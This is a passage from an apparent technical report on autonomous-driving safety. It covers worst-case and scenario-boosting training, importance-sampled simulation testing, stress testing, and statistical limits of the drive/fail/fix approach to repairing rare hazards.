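Most later methods are less extreme. A developer who knows in advance which situations should count for more can reweight them by fixed factors, such as the scarcity weights in the first section. A developer who doesn't know can use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst mix of situations within a set distance of the training mix.

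*Contextures* (2025), a thesis on the theory of machine learning, describes two common ways to target the worst cases in training. Conditional value at risk is the average loss on the worst fraction of the data, such as the worst 1%. It equals the ordinary average loss when the fraction is the whole dataset, and the maximum loss when the fraction is a single example. Group DRO divides the data into groups and minimises the loss on the worst group. After each step, it multiplies each group's weight by a number that grows exponentially with that group's loss.

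The thesis describes the results in practice as mixed, citing a large study in which reweighting did no better than well-tuned ordinary training on most real datasets. Its explanation is that a network with more parameters than training examples can often fit all of them, and once every individual loss is zero, the weighted total is zero whatever the weights are. The weights then affect the course of training but have little effect on the final model. Linear models trained in small enough steps end up exactly the same with different weights, and very wide networks end up nearly the same.

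A small demonstration used six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all produced the same linear model. Their results differed only when a penalty on large parameter changes was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

This does not contradict the face-detection result. That network had nearly three times as many parameters as training examples, and ordinary training had still not fitted all the examples after 14,000 passes. FOL fitted them all sooner, but the experiment can't show that ordinary training would have produced a worse model if it had continued.

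### Finding the rare scenes

*Contextures* lists changing the training set among the remedies, which for rare situations usually means finding more examples. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this is. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, combined 11 existing driving datasets into 423,798 images. Annotators then spent eight months searching every image for 90 rare classes, including firefighters, wheelchairs, people on crutches and animals. Of the 344,966 images in the training and validation sets, fewer than 250 contain any given one of the 30 rarest classes, and for some classes the number is below 50.

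The team then tested whether software could do the searching. Given a description such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches", a model ranks all the images by how well they match. The best method achieved a mean average precision of 14.27%, where 100% would mean ranking every relevant image above every irrelevant one. At that average performance, the top 100 results for a class with 100 relevant images would include about 18 of them. Searches for cows often returned road signs with animals on them, and models could mistake a dirty windscreen for fog. Distant objects and road debris often look small to a camera, and small objects were especially difficult to find. One model scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third.

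A developer may not need to find every example. If 70 pictures are enough, a person can check the top few hundred results and keep the good ones. But these will tend to be the examples that software recognises most easily, and the driving model needs training on the harder ones.

### Scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz returned to worst-case training in 2026, this time for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the older methods have two flaws that make them unsuitable for it. A single wrong label can derail them, and they can only learn from examples already in the training set. Their alternative, scenario boosting, looks for the worst scenario class instead of the worst example:

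min over models of max over scenario classes (average loss on variations of the scenario)

Suppose someone mislabels a picture of an empty road as containing a pedestrian. A model that correctly detects no pedestrian is marked wrong and gets the maximal loss of 1. But the average loss might be only 0.01 on 200 similar pictures of empty roads, compared with 0.9 on 200 pictures of fallen motorcyclists. Scenario boosting therefore ignores the empty road and trains on the motorcyclists.

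The picker in this version of the game is Meteor, an AI agent that Mobileye built around a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. Mobileye first indexes millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a vision-language model writes a description of about 120 words and scores qualities such as visibility and rarity.

Meteor then examines the driving model's failures on its training set and forms a hypothesis about what they have in common. In one of Mobileye's examples, the model seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a person, and gave too little weight to people whose legs or head were hidden. Meteor turned this into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". It runs the driving model on the most informative results, and if the loss is significantly higher than average, it accepts the hypothesis and adds the examples to the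 training data. Otherwise, it treats the original failure as a one-off.

When the index contains too few examples, Mobileye generates more with Genario, a simulator introduced in its paper *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). Genario recreates a failure as realistic video and then varies the lighting, weather, road layout and position of the obstacle.

The main advance over group DRO is that nobody has to define the groups before training starts. But the announcements contain no measured safety results, such as the error on a scenario class before and after training, the effect on other classes, or any change in crashes or dangerous behaviour on the road. These May posts were still at the top of Mobileye's *Physical AI* page in August 2026. Until Mobileye publishes safety results, the best evidence comes from other teams' tests of parts of the approach.

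### Wrong labels and freak cases

Worst-case training gives the most weight to examples the model gets wrong, and some of these count as errors because the label is wrong. FOL would keep raising the weight of a mislabelled picture until the model had memorised the wrong label.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler offer two remedies. One is to train on a random sample small enough that it probably contains no bad examples. Their theorem requires about 4,600 rare examples for every bad one for the sample to still include enough rare examples, with a 3% risk of failure. Few of the classes that matter here could meet that condition. The other remedy is to let the algorithm ignore a limited number of examples. It would tend to ignore those with the highest losses, and a genuine but very unusual scene can look just like a labelling error.

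*GradTail* (Chen, Casser and colleagues, 2022) tries to separate useful rare examples from noise during training. It compares the direction in which each example would push the model with the average direction. An example that pushes at right angles to the average gets more weight, because the model can probably learn it without disturbing anything else. An example that pushes in the opposite direction gets no extra weight, because it may be noise. This is a sensible filter, but it could discard useful exceptions. A stop sign in a construction worker's hand calls for different behaviour from thousands of ordinary stop signs, and training on it might well push against the average.

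Averaging over a scenario class is the stronger defence, because random labelling errors rarely affect a whole class. It works less well against systematic errors. If the automatic labelling misses most people whose legs are hidden, it will record the driving model's failures on them as correct, so Meteor will not investigate those failures.

### What common cases lose

Improving a model on rare cases can make it worse at common ones. *AMD* (2025) describes this as a frequent problem in trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where other road users will go. Common situations make up nearly all of a car's driving, so even a small drop in performance on them could matter.

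Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, compared several ways of training the same model on Waymo's public data. The table gives errors in metres for the best of six predictions. For the hardest 1% of cases, the error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. For all cases, it is the distance between their endpoints.

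| Training method | Hardest 1% | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.81 | 0.654 |
| Showing hard scenes more often | 4.30 | 0.668 |
| Adding generated variations, without guidance | 4.56 | 0.612 |
| Adding generated variations, with guidance | 3.43 | 0.558 |

Showing the model the same hard scenes more often reduced the error on them by 11% but raised the overall error by 2%. Park and colleagues attribute this increase to overfitting, in which the model learns irrelevant details of the repeated scenes. Their method uses a traffic simulator to create new versions of each hard scene. It keeps the road user that the model got wrong close to its recorded path, varies the movements of the others, and discourages collisions and driving off the road. This reduced the error on the hardest cases by 29% and the overall error by 15%, but each training pass took up to 36% longer. The team found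 the same pattern on a second dataset and with a second model.

More recent results still show the trade-off. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the error at the end of the path by 28.8% compared with the next-best method on the hardest 1% of cases in nuScenes, another driving dataset. On the easier cases, its average error along the path was 0.16 metres, slightly worse than an earlier method's 0.14 metres, although its error at the end of the path was slightly better.

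In older results on recordings of people walking, showing hard examples more often during training reduced the end-of-path error on the hardest 1% of cases by 15%, but raised it by 58% on the easier cases. Reweighting the loss reduced the error on the hardest 1% by only 3% and left the easier cases almost unchanged, much as the theory in *Contextures* would suggest.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each group causes. Suppose that a car's failures changed by the same percentages as the prediction errors, although the two are different measures. In the worked example from the first section, 15% fewer pedestrian failures would prevent 15,000 units of harm, and 58% more routine failures would add about 580. Once the car fails in only one pedestrian scene in 100,000, the same changes would prevent 150 units and still add about 580. Worst-case training is therefore most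 useful while the rare class is still much more dangerous than the rest, and a developer has to judge when the difference has become too small to justify continuing.

The trade-off may also be smaller in models with more room to separate the cases. In a toy problem with only two features, GradTail improved the boundary around a rare class but lowered overall accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised overall accuracy from 76.8% to 77.2%.

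### The worst loss and the worst harm

A training loss measures how wrong the model is, and the most wrong answer is not always the most dangerous. If a model misreads an odd billboard 90% of the time and misses a fallen rider 10% of the time, training to reduce the highest loss would prioritize the billboard, even though missing the rider is more dangerous.

Rao and colleagues distinguish between cases that are hard to predict and cases with a high risk of collision, which they measure by how soon two road users would collide if they kept moving as they were. Steadily following another car at a short distance, for example, is dangerous but easy to predict. For predictions two seconds ahead on nuScenes, SAIL's error at the end of the path was 1.58 metres on the hardest 1% of cases and 0.40 metres on the riskiest 1%. A developer who trained on the cases with the largest errors would therefore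 miss many of the riskiest ones.

The obvious correction is to multiply each class's loss by the severity of a failure. The billboard then gets no weight, because misreading it harms nobody. But severity alone gives a situation that occurs once a century the same priority as an equally severe one that occurs every day. Multiplying by exposure as well gives the class's contribution to expected harm, but it makes the weights depend on frequency again, which proponents of this view wanted to avoid.

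Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave severity and exposure out of their formula because they consider a failure that recurs whenever conditions are roughly the same to be a disaster for safety, even if the average time between failures looks acceptable. That is a judgement about what counts as safe, which better training data can't settle. In practice, they could still consider severity informally when choosing which of Meteor's findings to act on first.

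### Classes nobody can name

Scenario boosting can only target failures Meteor can describe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario the agent can name, and Mobileye says it isn't pursuing "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that developers can't realistically train for them. Many small failures of that kind could still add up to a large risk, depending on whether anyone can list most of the rare cases.

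The restriction is looser than it sounds, because engineers name the group after seeing the failure. No engineer had to predict that people with hidden legs would be a problem, and that description covers both someone behind a barrier and someone in a long coat. Other methods need no names. FOL and conditional value at risk focus directly on the examples with the highest losses, though they give up the averaging that protects against wrong labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) takes a middle course, using examples with group labels to decide how much weight the others should get, but someone still has to choose the groups.

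All of these methods start from recorded examples. If the training set contains no fallen motorcyclist, Meteor has no failure on that case to explain. Meteor might still reach the case through a related failure, such as not detecting people lying on the pavement, and Genario could then produce as many variations as training required. Without a related failure, a developer would have to think of the fallen motorcyclist independently.

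## The view that rare events can be tested by making them frequent in simulation

A developer who has thought of a fallen motorcyclist can put one in front of a simulated car a thousand times in an afternoon. Those runs show how often the car fails when it meets a fallen rider, but not how often it will fail this way on the road, where such riders almost never appear. Supporters of accelerated testing want to use simulation to estimate both rates. They make dangerous moments far more common than in real traffic, count the crashes, and then adjust the count to reflect how rare those moments really are.

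### What random testing costs

The simplest use of a simulator is to copy ordinary traffic and let the car drive until it crashes. If each trial fails with probability *p*, then *N* trials produce about *Np* failures. As with counts of road deaths, the relative error shrinks with the square root of that number:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(*Np*)

An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. For a car that fails once in a million trials, that means 100 million trials. (This is one standard error. Being 95% confident of landing within 10% takes 384 million.)

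Simulated trials cost less than real miles, but they still take computer time, and more of them are needed as the car improves. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, describes running simulations for about a month to compare vision models that were 99.99% accurate, which means they failed once in 10,000 cases. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million with the same precision would take a hundred times as many trials.

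### Correcting for the exaggeration

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials. Let P(*x*) be the probability of some sequence of traffic events *x* on real roads, and let fail(*x*) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

true rate = Σ P(*x*) × fail(*x*)

Now suppose the simulator produces *x* with a different probability, q(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(*x*) changes nothing:

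true rate = Σ q(*x*) × [P(*x*) / q(*x*)] × fail(*x*)

This is an average over events drawn from q, so testers can estimate it by running *N* trials in the exaggerated traffic:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × Σ [P(*xᵢ*) / q(*xᵢ*)] × fail(*xᵢ*)

The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is the weight given to each crash. If the simulator makes an event 1,000 times as common as it is in real traffic, a crash in that event counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can happen in real traffic.

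Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000, the car crashes in 1% of those cases, and nothing else makes it crash. The true rate is then one crash in a million trips. In simulation, testers make the cut-in happen on one trip in ten, which is 1,000 times its real frequency, and run 100,000 trips. They see about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they count each crash as a thousandth of a crash, which gives 0.1 crashes in 100,000 trips, or one in a million. The error is about 10%, the same as they would get from 100 million trips with cut-ins at their real frequency.

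Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, show that the ideal simulator would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Each failure would then have a weight equal to the true failure rate, so a single trial would give the exact rate. Building such a simulator would require already knowing that rate, but testers can try to approximate the ideal simulator.

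The estimate can be badly wrong when the car has a kind of failure that the testers did not exaggerate. Suppose the car also has a fault that makes it crash once in ten million ordinary trips, which adds 10% to the true crash rate. The test contains 90,000 ordinary trips, so the fault would not appear in more than 99% of such tests. If it did appear, that one crash would have a weight of 1.1 instead of 0.001, and the estimated rate would jump twelvefold. The average over many such tests would be correct, but a company usually runs only one. Arief makes the same point about likelihood ratios, which "can blow up" unless the exaggerated traffic covers every way in which the car fails.

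### The curse of rarity

Real driving involves many more choices than one cut-in, because every nearby driver keeps adjusting speed and position. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for all those adjustments. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) counts more than 1,400 variables in one 20-second overtaking scenario.

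Small distortions compound over that many variables. Suppose the ratio at each step averages 1, has a standard deviation of 0.1, and doesn't depend on the other steps. After *T* steps the variance of the combined weight is 1.01*ᵀ* − 1, which is 1.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. At a tenth of a second per step, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds. A few crashes with enormous weights then determine the result, which is why most early tests of this type covered only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

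Engineers call this the curse of dimensionality, where there are too many possible situations for any dataset to cover. Liu and Feng argue that automated driving also suffers from a separate "curse of rarity", where even plentiful data hardly ever contain the event that matters. The board game Go has an astronomical number of positions, yet programs learned to play it superbly, partly because every game ends in a win or a loss they can learn from. By contrast, a simulated car can finish a million drives without a crash, and those drives contain almost no information about what causes one.

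Rarity and high dimensionality are hard to handle together, because importance sampling, which deals with rarity, breaks down in many dimensions, and deep learning, which handles many dimensions, learns little when nearly every example is uninformative. Liu and Feng write that methods for rebalancing training data usually cope with ratios of common to rare examples of up to a thousand to one, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. They also think the industry's talk of a "long tail" misidentifies the difficulty, because even a single kind of event is hard to learn from if it happens once in a million scenes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The problem gets worse as the car improves, since a safer car has fewer failures to study.

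### Teaching traffic when to misbehave

Liu and Feng's group at the University of Michigan tried to solve both problems together. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the traffic around the car under test. The surrounding vehicles usually drive as people do in recorded data, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely than usual to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The simulator tracks the likelihood ratio.

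The network was trained by reinforcement learning, with the outcome of each simulated drive as its only feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses every step, and most steps have nothing to do with a crash. The "dense" version estimates at each step whether a crash is possible within a short time, such as the next second. It deletes the steps where a crash isn't possible, joins the rest together, and uses only those to learn from the outcome. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and hit it. Training skipped the 28 uninformative steps in between.

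In a preliminary experiment, the network's only task was to cause crashes. It controlled the eight nearest vehicles, and every tenth of a second it gave each one of 33 instructions: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations. The dense method discarded 80.5% of the drives and 99.3% of the steps. With it, the network learned to raise the crash rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the full data.

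Estimating the crash rate requires more caution, because crashes with very unequal weights make the estimate noisy. Feng and colleagues therefore penalised the network for each crash in proportion to the crash's likelihood ratios, which amounts to minimising the variance of the estimate. They also had to keep the traffic's behaviour fixed while gathering training data. When it changed as the network learned, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the true rate, possibly because the network had learned some ways for a crash to happen and neglected others.

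They then tested two simulated driving systems and a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The Lincoln drove on closed tracks while the software inserted virtual traffic around it. The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Random testing | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
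| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane motorway, the car crashed once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic and once in 312 runs in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed, and so did the mix of crash types, the impact speeds and the near misses. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent, but testing was only 2,100 times as fast because the crashes had unequal weights. The team needed about 290 weighted crashes to get the precision that 30 ordinary ones would have given.

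These speed-ups from the trained traffic are relative to random testing in the same simulated traffic. They are strong evidence that the method recovers the simulator's crash rate, but they can't show whether real roads have that rate. Feng and colleagues also left out weather, road furniture and temporary changes such as roadworks, varying only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles.

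The group has since built the method into a proposed safety examination that an outside body could run without seeing a company's software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pair the statistical test with one closer to a driving-licence test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a licence-style test of 14 basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in, with three runs of every case because the car may not behave the same way twice. This test is a response to a study, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. That finding is evidence against the emphasis on rare situations.

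### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

A developer who wants to repair a car needs examples of its failures, and preferably likely ones. Adaptive stress testing searches for them directly. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start from the observation that a simulator can nearly always produce a crash somehow. An oncoming driver can swerve at the last moment, and no car could avoid the collision. So they look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure:

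maximise p(*x*₁) × p(*x*₂) × … × p(*x*ₜ), subject to the system failing

Here each *x* is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's manoeuvre, and its probability depends on the situation at that moment. The search's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, plus a bonus if it reaches a failure or minus a penalty if it ends without one. The penalty grows with the distance by which the search missed the failure, so near misses guide it towards collisions. Because the search works by choosing the simulator's random numbers, it can test software whose inner workings are hidden.

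The team applied this search to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds one pilot took to respond, so that pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the pilot's second delay used up the remaining time. Engineers could act on that example, and Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers. A variant of the search helps check software updates by running the old and new systems side by side and looking for cases where only the new one fails.

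None of this gives a failure rate. The 18% is the success rate of a search designed to cause collisions, in encounters chosen because they were likely to lead to one. A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive, because it may have missed some. *RADE* (2025) has the same limitation. It generates roundabout traffic at an adjustable level of risk, and raised the average crash rate from 7.3% to 88.9%, partly by tripling the volume of traffic. This produces many crashes to study but doesn't show how often they would happen on real roads.

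Lee and colleagues report the rate for ACAS X from separate simulations at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In 75 million random encounters, ACAS X had 3.63 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 4.36 for TCAS, the system it was due to replace. ACAS X therefore had about 27,000 near collisions, enough to bring the random error in its rate below 1%. Random testing was practical because every trial began with aircraft already in an encounter, which left out the long stretches of empty sky. Car testers have no equally simple way to leave out uneventful driving, because trouble can start from almost any ordinary scene.

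If a regulator needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, testers can count doubtful cases as failures. Arief recommends this when nobody can map the failures exactly, since the estimate should then overstate the failure rate rather than understate it. When there are many dimensions, though, the doubtful region becomes so large that the limit is too loose to be useful.

### When simulated people behave too well

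Importance sampling corrects for the testers' exaggeration by weighting each simulated event by P(*x*), its probability in real traffic, divided by its probability in the simulation. In practice, P(*x*) comes from a model of how people drive. If people run red lights half as often in the model as in real traffic, the estimate of red-light crashes will be half the true figure, however many trials the testers run. If nobody runs red lights in the model, the estimate will omit those crashes, and weighting cannot correct the omission.

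*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) shows how much a simulated crash count can depend on the behavior of the surrounding traffic. The researchers ran one driving system through five million short trips, about 1.2 million miles, in each of two simulations. It had no crashes in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and 276 in traffic fitted to recorded human driving. SUMO's standard traffic is designed to be free of accidents, so the system had no crashes there because of how the other simulated drivers behaved.

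The aircraft study has a similar limitation. Lee and colleagues assumed that pilots always obey warnings, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. Their search therefore could not show what happens when a pilot freezes or climbs after an instruction to descend.

Recordings alone don't solve the problem because, as Sarkar and Czarnecki point out, they often contain only typical behaviour. They fill the gap with a theory of how drivers make poor decisions. In their model, a simulated driver chooses a manoeuvre with a probability that grows with

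e^(λ × benefit of the manoeuvre)

A driver with a large λ nearly always picks the best option, one with λ at zero chooses at random, and one with a negative λ prefers bad options. Each driver has separate values for keeping a distance, leaving time to react and making progress, which produces eight styles of cutting in. Sampling from the dangerous styles was about 10,000 times faster than random testing. A developer can also use the approach to identify which kind of driver causes the trouble, but that driver's behavior comes from the theory rather than from observation.

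Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, looked for a pattern in the data that would extend to rare behaviour. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with the uncertainty of the prediction as a standard deviation. They then measured how many standard deviations, σ, the real acceleration was from the prediction. Many simulators assume that these surprises follow a bell curve, on which large ones are almost impossible. Across recordings from the United States, Europe and China, a different curve fitted better:

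chance of a surprise larger than σ = (1 + σ/*a*)^(1/*k*)

Here *a* sets the scale, and the negative number *k* sets how slowly the chance falls. On average, surprises beyond five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve implied. The power law came within about 12% of the observed frequency.

Part of that gap probably comes from the network underestimating the spread of accelerations, not from how people drive. With the values that Chen and colleagues fitted to Waymo's data, the true spread is about twice what the network predicted, and about 3% of accelerations lie beyond five predicted standard deviations. A bell curve widened to match that spread would put 1.6% there, which is too low by a factor of two instead of 71,000. But at 20 predicted standard deviations, the power law gives one event in about 2,200, while even the widened bell curve gives effectively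 none.

When surprises followed a bell curve, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. Real drivers would have had about 70 crashes over that distance. When surprises followed a power law, the simulated drivers crashed 3.1 times per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality, even though Chen and colleagues had not adjusted the simulation to match the real figure. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because the published significance test implies that the simulated rate came from only a handful of crashes. The underlying rate in the simulation could easily be half or twice as high.

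The law also covers less than a safety test needs. It describes accelerations over fractions of a second, and Chen and colleagues assume that surprises, measured against the predicted spread, follow the same pattern in every situation. The law was fitted to vehicles, so it does not cover a child running after a ball. It sets no upper limit on acceleration, although tyres and brakes limit how sharply a real car can slow down.

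### Worlds built from video

A car can also encounter unusual places, which models fitted to traffic data don't supply. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,375 dashcam videos of American roadworks into 4,244 simulated scenes from 17 cities. A single dashcam doesn't measure distance reliably, so the software matches each video to nearby Google Street View images with known positions, then rebuilds the road, vehicles, cones and barriers in three dimensions.

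To check the scenes, the team replayed each drive on an independent map. The human drivers had all got through without incident, so a penalty in the simulator probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. Scenes passed if their replay scored above 90 out of 100, and 2,201 did. These scenes were difficult for existing planning software, which had been trained on normal driving. The best planner, which combined learning with fixed rules, scored 57.5, a purely rule-based one scored 53, and purely learned ones scored between 18 and 33. A common failure was not making the lane changes the roadworks required.

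Passing the replay check is only partial evidence of realism. The planners received the exact position of every object, so the test doesn't measure whether a car would have recognised the cones. A scene's placement on the map may also be off by 3 to 9 metres, which could exceed the width of a lane (about 3.5 metres). The filter may discard some of the hardest scenes too. When Ghosh and colleagues applied the same replay score to an established set of difficult drives, the average was 85, below their threshold. The videos include unusual roads but no crashes, and they can't be used to estimate how often a car would encounter roadworks, because the team chose them for having roadworks.

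Latent world models learn the simulator itself. They compress camera and sensor data into a compact internal state, then predict how that state will change after each action by the car. In principle, such a model could generate any street in any weather. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) reviews dozens of these models and finds recurring problems. Small errors accumulate over long simulations, and the models generate things that shouldn't be there. More realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving in closed-loop tests, so the review proposes a common set of closed-loop measures.

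Those measures would show whether a generated world is useful for training and comparing driving systems. Estimating a crash rate also requires evidence that dangerous events arise in the generated world about as often as on real roads. A flawless video of a pedestrian stepping into the road can still appear a hundred times too often, and importance sampling can't correct for that unless the testers know the true frequency.

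### Calibrating against real crashes

Proponents accept that errors in the traffic model can mislead, as Liu and Feng themselves warn, so they adjust the model until it reproduces what happens on real roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the Michigan group's proposal, describes a model that combines ordinary driving behaviour from published road data with human errors such as running red lights and failing to yield at roundabouts. The researchers set the probabilities of these errors using five years of Michigan crash records, so that the simulated crashes matched the real ones in overall rate, type and location. Matching the types matters because a simulator with too many red-light runners and too few tailgaters could still produce the right overall crash rate.

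Importance sampling also lets testers correct some mistakes without running more trials. If new records showed that dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000, the testers in the earlier example would double the weight of each crash and get a rate of two in a million. A comparison between two systems can also be correct despite errors that would make an absolute estimate badly wrong. ACAS X had fewer near collisions than TCAS on all three sets of simulated encounters that Lee and colleagues list, although the reduction ranged from 17% to 54% depending on the set.

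Chen and colleagues have less confidence in simulators that match real crash rates only after correction. They cite an earlier simulator that reached plausible rates by accepting only some of the collisions its driver model produced, an adjustment of several orders of magnitude. A model that needs such a large correction may produce the wrong kinds of crashes as well as the wrong number. The Michigan test has a similar but smaller problem because it excludes runs in which the car behaves abnormally, for example by getting stuck, and a stuck car can be a hazard on a real street.

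Calibration works best for crashes that appear often in five years of records. Those records contain few fallen motorcyclists facing traffic, so for such cases the simulator still depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution. The records also describe people driving among other people, and drivers may behave differently around a robotaxi. They may follow a cautious one too closely or misjudge when it will brake, which may help explain Waymo's smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes. Only data from roads with driverless cars can show how people behave around them, so a company entering a new city would have to base that part of its model on data from elsewhere.

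## Whether repairing failures one at a time makes a system safe

Engineers have to repair the failures that test drives and simulations expose. The simplest approach is drive/fail/fix, in which they operate the system until it fails, repair the cause and carry on driving. Most software improves this way. Whether this approach can make a car safe depends on how many different hazards remain and how often a repair works.

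### Two cars with the same failure rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) described two hypothetical cars, each with one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Engineers test both cars for a billion miles and repair whatever they find.

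If one kind of surprise occurs at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it hasn't appeared after *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Assuming that every repair works, the failure rate after testing is the sum over all the kinds that haven't appeared yet:

remaining rate = Σ *r* × e^(−*rn*)

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise before repairs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Average appearances of each kind in the test | 10 | 0.01 |
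| Share of kinds that appear at least once | over 99.99% | 1% |
| Miles per surprise after repairs | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

In the second example, the engineers have made about a thousand successful repairs, but the car is only 1% better. Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling. To halve that car's failure rate, the fleet would have to drive 69 billion miles, which would take about 350 years at Waymo's 2026 pace.

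Neither example describes a real car, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. A real car probably encounters a mixture of more frequent and very rare surprises. Suppose half of its surprises come from 50 of the more frequent kinds and half from 50,000 of the very rare ones. Over the first 300 million miles, repairs would cut the failure rate by nearly half. Over the next 700 million, they would cut it by only another 5%. A developer who projected the early trend forward would greatly overestimate how safe the car would become.

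### Diminishing returns in ordinary software

Software engineers have studied this problem with reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability after its latest repair from its record of past failures and repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who ran six programs and removed faults as they appeared. One of the programs still failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair, but on 0.08% after the sixth. Those repairs held and made the program about 1,300 times more reliable.

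Butler and Finelli then calculated how long it would take to reach the standard for flight-control software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. In their model, each repair to this program divides the failure probability by about four, so engineers would have to remove 23 faults. The 23rd fault causes a failure so rarely that finding it would take an average of 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

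The other programs gave similar results, with the last fault taking between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The shortest wait was for the program that improved fastest, with each repair cutting its failure probability 37-fold. Better repairs don't shorten the wait by much, because engineers can't repair a fault until it causes a failure. Butler and Finelli also tried an easier case, a system that receives one input a minute and that engineers can test a thousand times faster than real time. The last fault still took between 19 and 66 years to find.

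These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but in their 1993 paper on ultrahigh dependability, Littlewood and Strigini showed the same slowdown in data from the debugging of a real program. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the program's total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while its estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds.

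In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams studied failures in large IBM programs. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. IBM learned of such faults because many customers were running the same software at once, much as a large fleet can encounter a hazard that one car never would.

Adams's result is good evidence that rare faults are numerous, but together they can still do little harm. A thousand faults that each appear once in 5,000 years would cause one failure every five years between them. Whether that matters depends on what the failure does and how often the program's other faults appear. A car may also have many rare hazards that add little to its total risk, so a developer needs to know their combined rate as well as their number.

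### Estimating the hazards nobody has seen

A developer can't count hazards it has never met, but it can estimate how often it will meet them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method, now called Good-Turing estimation, during their wartime codebreaking. Ecologists use it to judge how complete a survey of species is. It relies on the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

rate of surprises of unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / miles driven

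Suppose one kind of surprise occurs at rate *r* per mile. Its chance of appearing exactly once in *n* miles is *rn* × e^(−*rn*). Its chance of not appearing at all is e^(−*rn*), and in that case it adds *r* to the rate of surprises not yet seen. On average it adds *r* × e^(−*rn*), which is its chance of appearing exactly once, divided by *n*. Adding up all the kinds gives the formula, which can be used without knowing the rate of any kind or how many kinds there are.

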